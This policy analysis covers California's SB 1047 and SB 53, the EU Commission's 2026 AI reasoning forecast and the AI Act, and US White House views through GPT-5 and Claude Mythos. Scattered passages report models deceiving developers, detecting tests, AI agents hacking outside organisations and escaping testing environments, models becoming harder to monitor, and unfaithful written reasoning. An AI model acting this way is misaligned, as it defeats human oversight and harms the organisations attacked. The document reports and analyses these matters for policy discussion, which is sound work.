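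Some opponents thought the evidence of danger was too weak. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this letter and similar arguments from others in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to wait until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally that estimates of the probability of disaster from AGI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them.

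These claims concerned what was known rather than what machines could ever do. They were defensible descriptions of the evidence in August 2024, and the Assembly committee had reached a similar view of GPT-4. But they did not answer the main argument for the bill, which concerned models trained with about ten times as much computation as any in use. Opponents also needed a reason to think that those models would be harmless, or that there would be time to legislate after seeing them.

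Other objections would have applied even if the models were plainly dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the requirements were vague and compliance costs were high, and thought the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. It also argued that users should be responsible for the harm they intend. This argument was especially relevant to open models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers could not foresee or block every use. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI also opposed the bill.

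The bill's backers had answers to some of these objections. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so nobody had to build a kill switch into a downloadable model. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign site for the bill, pointed out that the $100 million condition spared nearly all startups and that developers could still release open models after testing them.

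The objection about evidence is also hard to reconcile with the one about liability. A company confident that its model cannot help to kill large numbers of people has little reason to fear liability for mass deaths. It might still dislike the audits, paperwork and legal uncertainty, but those are ordinary business costs and provide no evidence about what AI can do.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

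In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who said there was "no problem here to solve".

Two of his reasons concerned capability, though in neither did he claim that AI was weak. He warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that regulating only large models could give the public a "false sense of security". This assumes that dangerous abilities will spread more widely than the bill's drafters expected. He also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He was asking for evidence about how the systems were developing, without predicting what it would show.

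Newsom's remaining reasons were unrelated to the models' capabilities. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also feared that it would hold back innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

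Some of this is unconvincing as an argument against the bill. If small models may be just as dangerous, the state needs a broader law rather than a veto. Considering where a system is used makes sense for software that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients, but someone could get help making a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot at home. Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill partly because it "doesn't go far enough", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

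The most influential part of the message was probably its language. Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and praised work "rooted in science and fact", implying that SB 1047 was based on something else. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, although Newsom was distinguishing between kinds of evidence, not between real and imitation reasoning. The bill's supporters included some of the world's leading AI scientists, but their forecasts did not meet his standard.

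### What changed by June 2025

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The final report concluded that the models had improved rapidly since the veto and that the evidence of risk had grown even since the draft.

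The working group attributed much of the progress to better chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers had found that models did better when they used more computation while answering, as well as during training. The group cited OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It also described AI agents that could do tasks such as booking reservations and ordering groceries with little supervision.

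Some of the evidence directly concerned dangerous abilities. On a test of virology knowledge, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. The working group also cited signs that models could deceive their developers and could often detect when they were being tested, which could make safety tests less reliable.

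Apple's researchers published their puzzle experiment in the same month. The two findings are compatible, because a model that fails at long puzzles may still answer difficult questions about viruses. The virology score was more relevant to a state worried about biological weapons.

Still, most of the evidence came from reports by the companies themselves, which have commercial reasons to present their models as powerful and other reasons to play down the risks. A high score on written questions does not show that a novice could make a virus in a laboratory. The working group accepted that evidence about biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control was still inconclusive. It also reported that most experts thought models could not carry out multi-day programming projects on their own. That judgement was outdated within a few months, as AI agents began to transform software engineering.

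Lofgren's statement about the lack of evidence was reasonable in August 2024, but it was much weaker less than a year later. Nobody had died, but some developers could no longer rule out the kind of danger the bill was meant to address. A policy of waiting for evidence therefore needs someone to keep looking for it and a way to revise the decision quickly when it appears.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

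SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. According to its opening findings, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the working group's report reflects advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risks.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training computation | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
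| Developers with the most duties | Any developer of a covered model | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Public framework that the developer must follow |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Requires a published transparency report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
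| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Main civil penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first violation that harms or endangers people or property, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, ten times the maximum under SB 53 for one violation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

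The comparison makes Newsom's stated reasons for the veto less convincing. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains the veto by his opposition to standards based only on a model's size and computational resources. Yet SB 53 sets its threshold at the same number of computing operations as SB 1047, and imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. Those duties do not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The law also does little about small models beyond finding that they may need further legislation. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds after reading the working group's report, but the simpler explanation is that he objected more to what SB 1047 required than to which models it covered. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases or require audits, and its penalties are much smaller.

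This makes it hard to say how much the new evidence changed policy. It gave Newsom and the legislature a respectable reason to act, and SB 53's findings rely on it. Newsom might have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 in 2024, or vetoed SB 1047 again in 2025, but he faced neither choice.

The working group's evidence also exposed a weakness in SB 53's threshold. The threshold counts computation from later rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not the computation a model uses while answering. R1 showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less training computation than before. The threshold therefore becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. SB 1047 would have let an agency change its threshold, but under SB 53 state officials can only recommend updates, which they must do every year from 2027.

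### Whether rules should wait for evidence

By early 2025, many people had adopted the phrase "evidence-based AI policy". Li and sixteen other researchers argued in an article that policymakers should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before pursuing "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues published a reply in February that began with the mock declaration "Nope, I'm against evidence-based policy", to show how hard it is to oppose something with that name.

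Casper and colleagues distinguished between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They agreed that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule. They drew the opposite conclusion for process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents would provide the missing knowledge. They defended compute thresholds on the same grounds. They argued that if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a company only fills in some unnecessary forms, and that governments do not yet have agencies that can test every model well enough to use a better measure.

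They added that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies share what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a full account of why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also difficult to study, and a good safety record may only mean that nothing has failed yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

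SB 1047 combined process rules for safety plans and incident reports with a substantive ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. SB 53 kept most of the process rules and dropped the ban. This approach is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. It is also compatible with Li's article, which reserved the high standard for highly committal policies, so the two sides were closer than their slogans suggested.

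### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argued that calls for more evidence are a familiar way to delay regulation. They printed three quotations with the subject removed and invited readers to guess their sources. One came from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change, and the third from Lofgren's letter. Asking for more evidence is wrong only when enough already exists, and the similar wording of the quotations doesn't show whether it does.

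The working group also made the comparison with tobacco, noting that studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. A 1954 American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly stressing uncertainty, and the first warning did not appear on American cigarette packets until 1966. California had no comparable evidence about AI in 2024, when no model had caused a catastrophe and the models in question did not yet exist.

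Fossil fuels are a better comparison because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could observe it. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil later made accurate forecasts of warming but publicly called such forecasts speculative. The climate predictions rested on well-understood physics, and independent scientists reached similar results. AI forecasts have no equivalent theory behind them, and experts still disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid.

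Tobacco and oil companies also hid evidence of danger, whereas AI companies published much of the evidence that the working group used. The group expressly declined to claim that AI companies had the same motives. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 shows that a company can publish risks and still resist binding rules, but it is not evidence of a cover-up. Casper and colleagues had firmer grounds for complaining that Li and four co-authors had not disclosed, in their article, ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

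Tobacco and climate change are also a biased sample, because people remember them for warnings that were right. Anyone who looked only at such cases would conclude that doubters are always wrong. Critics also called the danger unproven when Drexler warned about self-replicating machines, and those machines have still not appeared.

The comparison with tobacco and oil does show that a company can know far more about its product than the public does. AI developers can test a model for months before anyone outside sees it. This is a good reason to require disclosure, even if the models turn out to be safe, but a much weaker reason for a ban.

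### The case for waiting and the evidence dilemma

Those who would rather wait have a reasonable reply. Casado's question about marginal risk is fair, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. SB 1047 and SB 53 both reflect this by excluding harm from information available elsewhere. The working group also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability not based on data gives legislators little guidance on how strict a rule should be.

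Process rules may also cost more than Casper and colleagues suggest. They called the downside of unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which may be true of filling in a form. But the working group said a federal programme to collect reports of cyber incidents could cost billions of dollars over ten years. It also noted that people often fail to report incidents, such as bad reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. A government could then mistake a lack of reports for evidence of safety.

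However, the evidence a rule needs should depend on what the rule costs. Suppose a reporting law costs developers and the state $10 million a year. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion of damage, so the law would pay for itself by preventing one such incident every 100 years. A law costing $500 million a year would have to prevent one every two years. Both costs are invented, and nobody knows how many incidents either law would prevent. But the calculation shows why evidence too weak to justify a costly ban might still justify a cheap duty to report.

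The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by Bengio, called the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to limit the damage if capabilities improve suddenly. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that a sudden leap in ability could make it too late to act even before the technology becomes entrenched. To address this, the working group proposed rules that produce evidence, including disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

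SB 53 follows that advice only in part. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but most other reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that reports would be consistent. A narrow definition also means the state will learn less from near misses, which are the best evidence available before a disaster.

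The law partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks they find when using their models internally. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must also give the legislature and governor an anonymised report on incidents every year, unless a federal law overrides SB 53 first.

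## The European Commission's claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the laws and budgets of the European Union (EU). At a conference on May 20, 2025, she said AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She offered no evidence for the forecast. In November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, which they regarded as advertising she had repeated.

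### An example in a budget speech

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) makes the claim in two sentences, as part of an argument for a more flexible long-term budget rather than a discussion of safety. Officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, allocating 90% of the money from the start and leaving less than 4% for flexible use. Von der Leyen used AI, and then natural disasters, as examples of how quickly expectations go out of date. She said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

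If the Commission's earlier estimate was wrong by 24 years, the 2026 estimate deserved little confidence either. It was also vague, because "approach human reasoning" does not specify a task, a test or how close AI would have to come. Others then made the claim stronger. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarised it as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning. The headline of Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* referred to machines that surpass people, which von der Leyen had not mentioned in the speech.

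### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, formally requested the evidence behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI developers use. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had supported California's SB 1047.

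The scientists' letter named only the three executives. Omitting Bengio made the basis for the Commission's claim look weaker than it was, since he is a university professor better known for warning about AI than for selling it. But one professor's opinion doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks, and outsiders can't check the private knowledge of Commission staff. L'Indipendente's account gives no source for the older estimate of 2050.

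The ICCL also found that the Commission's reply contained at least one web link generated with ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson responded that staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight. The cited statements could still be true, but the link raises the possibility that officials looked for supporting quotations after the request arrived. It could equally come from someone tracking down statements they already knew.

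### Science against marketing

The ICCL published the letter on November 10, 2025, and within four days more than 200 academics had signed it. The signatories worked in cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, carefully examine companies' claims about their products and seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

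The letter's opening, which the blogger peberanek reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), described the executives' words as "marketing statements" driven by profit and ideology. This is boundary-work much as Gieryn described it. The signatories credited science with evidence, proof and impartiality, and placed the executives outside it. They also stood to gain, because if the Commission accepted their distinction, it would consult people like them.

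The distinction was fair, because the executives do have financial interests, but it was less clear-cut than the letter suggested. AI companies do much of the field's research, and their leaders see models before anyone outside does. The distinction also did not fit Bengio, a prominent scientist whom the Commission cited in support of the same forecast.

In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson denied that it was predicting human-level AI for 2026. The spokesperson said the Commission meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, adding, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." This reply framed the Commission's position as prudent and its critics as willing to tie a budget to old forecasts.

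Preparing for several scenarios is sensible, but von der Leyen had offered only one, with a date. In ordinary English, "we expect this to happen" is a prediction. The spokesperson could defend the denial only because approaching human reasoning is not quite the same as human-level AI. This fits LaCroix and colleagues' idea of glosslighting, because the audience heard a striking claim that was then presented to critics as a modest one, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

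### The demand for "formal proof"

The letter called the statement both "unscientific" and "inaccurate", and these charges need different evidence. The signatories could cite the disclosure to support the first charge, but the opening paragraphs gave no evidence about what AI systems could do, which the second required. CADE reports that the signatories stressed the lack of empirical data supporting predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But a forecast can lack support without being inaccurate. Nobody in November 2025 could know what models would do in 2026, and some evidence supported the forecast, including the previous summer's gold-medal results in mathematics.

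The letter also complained that the executives' statements did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof". The complaint about empirical evidence is reasonable. The Commission could have cited independent test results, compared past forecasts with what happened, or given a range of dates with probabilities.

Demanding a formal proof makes little sense for a forecast. A formal proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions, using rules that a computer can check. It can establish a theorem but not the year in which engineers will build something. To prove that a machine will or won't approach human reasoning, someone would first need an exact mathematical definition of human reasoning, and experts don't agree even on an informal one. Theorists can sometimes show that no efficient program solves every case of a problem, but such a result would be of little use to an official, because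 people can't solve every case either. The signatories' own verdict of "inaccurate" couldn't be formally proved either.

### From the speech to policy

A week after the letter, Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such speculation was shaping European policy. Shrishak, of the ICCL, had signed the letter, and Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. Their evidence is stronger for some policies than for others.

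The clearest documented use of the claim is in von der Leyen's speech, where she used it to argue for a flexible budget. Even there it probably made little difference, because she also cited the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, floods and heatwaves, any of which would have supported the same conclusion.

In April 2025, the Commission launched its AI Continent plan, meant to make Europe a leader in AI (CNRS, *Artificial intelligence*). The speech came a month later, so it can't have influenced the plan. However, Shrishak and Birhane quote the plan as saying that the next frontier models are "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". This is good evidence that the Commission had already written a similar expectation into policy, but it does not show that the Commission would have chosen different measures without that expectation.

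The link to the Apply AI strategy is only alleged. The strategy encourages organisations to consider AI when making strategic decisions, which Shrishak and Birhane see as copying the technology companies. The strategy's text, in a document from the Council of the EU, gives more ordinary aims, such as wider use of AI by small firms, more competitive industry, earlier medical diagnoses and better public services. A government could seek all of these with the models of 2025, even if it expected no further progress.

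The claim is harder to link to investment in computing. Shrishak and Birhane object to the EU's aim of tripling data centre capacity in five to seven years, and note that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. In September 2025, von der Leyen described plans to mobilise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, according to ChemXplore's *Keynote by President von der Leyen*. That month she gave independence as her reason for wanting European AI, as the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge* (2025) reports. A connection is plausible, because anyone who expects much more powerful models soon has an extra reason to build computing centres, but Shrishak and Birhane don't document one.

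### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

On November 19, 2025, nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Shrishak and Birhane had published their article two days earlier, so it could not discuss the proposal. The letter had warned in general terms that hype could lead to harmful policy changes, but the stated reasons for the delay were administrative.

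The Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies can most easily show that they comply by following technical standards, which the Commission requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on July 27, 2026, attributes a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

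| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law set fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they could again come before the standards are ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard since the amendment, and most of the rest were unfinished.

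Supporters of the change also spoke of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU delayed them without fixing them. These arguments don't depend on how well AI reasons. A belief in rapid progress could have led the Commission either to speed up the rules or to relax them.

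### How the Act defines capability

The delay did not affect the part of the Act most relevant to the dispute about reasoning, the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

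A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials can assess these capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools. As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's compute threshold. The Commission can add other models itself, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

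Officials can apply this definition without deciding whether a model really reasons. It is also relative to the best models, so the standard rises as they improve. The law would cover the same models even if von der Leyen's date were wrong by decades.

A relative standard does not measure how dangerous a model is. The best models would meet it even if they were harmless, while an older model could fall behind them and remain just as useful to a criminal. The presumption based on training computation partly solves the problem with older models, because the amount of computation used to train a model stays the same when a better one appears.

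### Enforcement by late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

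The first serious test of the EU's AI rules concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 24 the Commission had asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

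The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Uuk also describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify test results and the amount of computing power used. The scientists had found the same reliance on companies' claims in the budget speech. It matters more here because accepting a developer's mistaken safety assessment may leave people unprotected, whereas repeating an executive's forecast may only embarrass the Commission.

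The Commission had cited Bengio as a source for its expectation of rapid progress. According to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia, he was among the signatories of a separate letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

### How the forecast turned out

If "reasoning" means getting right answers to new problems, the Commission's forecast has held up well, and in mathematics and programming the word "approach" now looks too cautious. AI systems have answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and they do much of the work of professional programmers.

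Some mathematicians dispute the wider inference. In June 2026, more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Mind Matters quotes a passage that criticizes companies for using particular mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. The criticism is fair because a system can prove a theorem and still give poor advice about a lease or a family quarrel. But it doesn't weaken the mathematical results, and von der Leyen had said only that AI would approach human reasoning, not match people at everything, so she was largely right about capability.

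If "reasoning" refers to the internal process, nobody can judge whether the forecast was right, because people still disagree about which processes count as reasoning. If it means writing down steps that accurately describe how the model reached its answer, the evidence in 2026 was mostly discouraging. Experiments had already found that many written steps had little effect on the answers, and the Commission was asking why newer models seemed harder to monitor. People also misreport their own reasoning, so this evidence doesn't clearly show that AI failed to approach the human standard, but it matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading what it writes.

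### A good forecast from a poor source

The letter's charge that the Commission's claim was inaccurate therefore looks weaker now than when it was made, though its complaint about sourcing is still valid. The signatories mistakenly treated poor sourcing as proof that the claim was inaccurate.

An executive's forecast can be much weaker evidence than an independent test. Suppose an official gives a forecast a 20% chance of being true. An executive would make the forecast 90% of the time if it were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because optimism attracts investors. Hearing the executive should then raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If an independent test would come out positive 90% of the time when the forecast was true and 10% of the time when it was false, a positive result should raise the estimate from 20% to 69%.

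Statements from three executives would raise the figure to 46% if they were independent. The executives share the same incentive, so the figure should be lower. All these numbers are invented, but they show why a biased source deserves some weight and why adding more sources with the same bias helps less than one independent test.

Capability hype means claims about AI's abilities that go beyond the evidence, so a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true. Von der Leyen's statement fits this definition because she gave a single year, without a definition or a probability, and the Commission later supported it mainly with statements by executives who stood to gain. The basis it disclosed included nothing that would have alerted her if those executives had been wrong.

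## The White House's judgement of AI progress, from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" about AI. He was judging AI progress in general. Ten months later, the same administration cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two strongest models. AI systems had become much better at breaking into computers by then, and officials were responding to that specific ability, which outsiders could test.

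### GPT-5 and the "Goldilocks" verdict

Many people expected a leap from GPT-5 and were disappointed. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, blamed much of the disappointment on the launch. The software that assigned each question to a model malfunctioned, usage limits were tight, and users disliked the chatbot's new personality. The name also raised false hopes, because earlier GPT numbers had meant a bigger model trained with far more computation, but GPT-5 was a refinement. Within a week, the common view was that AI was approaching its limits.

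*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) sets out a broader argument by Sacks, a longtime Silicon Valley investor who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. He said the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave every competitor behind, but the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and the companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so people had to prompt them and check what they produced. Sacks called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" and described the situation as "Goldilocks". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also quotes the caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

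The clustering was real evidence against a single runaway model but little evidence about speed, because five companies can stay level with one another while all improving quickly. It was also less reassuring than Sacks suggested. If several companies reach a dangerous ability at about the same time, none of them can keep it from the public by holding back its own model. Many warnings about AI, such as those about biological weapons or hacking, had also never depended on one company winning.

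### What METR measured

The evaluation group METR had a more direct measure of progress. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long human experts need to complete each one. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. A successor that OpenAI released three months later reached about 2 hours 40 minutes, between the predictions of two earlier trends, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. The slower trend means more than threefold growth in a year and the faster one eightfold, so neither was a slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend".

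A model with a two-hour time horizon cannot necessarily take over every two-hour job. GPT-5 reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 26 minutes. If its success rate followed the usual logistic curve through those two points, it would have completed about 67% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. METR also found that agents did worse outside its tests. They could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In an earlier trial, experienced programmers had gained little or no productivity from early-2025 tools.

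Sacks was therefore right that people still had to check the models' work. The claim that AGI was overhyped depended on where the technology was heading, and a disappointing product launch was poor evidence of that. METR's trend showed that GPT-5 was no reason to expect less progress than before, although it did not show that AGI was close.

### The policy came before the verdict

The administration had opposed most AI regulation long before GPT-5. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, in January 2025. An attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws failed on July 1. On July 23, the administration published its AI Action Plan, and in the speech announcing it Trump called for a federal framework that would override state laws. Dean Ball, who left the White House soon afterwards, recalled Trump's call for a framework in an interview that Transformer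 quotes. Ball did not think the framework should be a moratorium, and called it "complete insanity" to protect companies from state law and liability merely because they published some safety documents.

The White House had spent the six months before GPT-5's launch removing obstacles to AI development. GPT-5's reception cannot have caused those earlier decisions, though it may have given the administration another justification for them. Transformer worried that the launch would leave "people like Sacks" with a false sense of security. That is plausible, but a better launch would probably not have led this White House to introduce new safety rules.

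On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. He also asked for a bill to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remained in force.

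The order's stated reasons were that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups; that some states would force AI models to produce ideologically biased answers; and that the United States had to stay ahead of its rivals. None of these requires AI progress to be slow. The argument about rivals is stronger if progress is fast, since a race for a technology that has reached its limits would hardly matter. The administration could believe that AI would transform the economy and still dismiss the warnings about it, so its policy did not depend on doubt about AGI.

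### Anthropic withholds a model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It withheld the model because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than nearly every human expert. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone else had a similar one. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

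The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that many were already in Washington for other meetings. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quoted Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who confirmed the meeting and said that Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks "to make sure that they were aware of them". Canadian officials and bankers discussed the model that Friday.

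No one had yet published an independent test of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, so Bessent and Powell were probably relying largely on the company's account. That was a reasonable basis for holding a meeting. A meeting takes little time, and if Anthropic had exaggerated, the banks would only have checked their defences sooner than they needed to.

### The precedent of GPT-2

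Critics remembered that OpenAI had held back an earlier model, GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) introduced the model and announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Many feared a flood of fake news. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative and reported that some accused OpenAI of withholding the model only for publicity.

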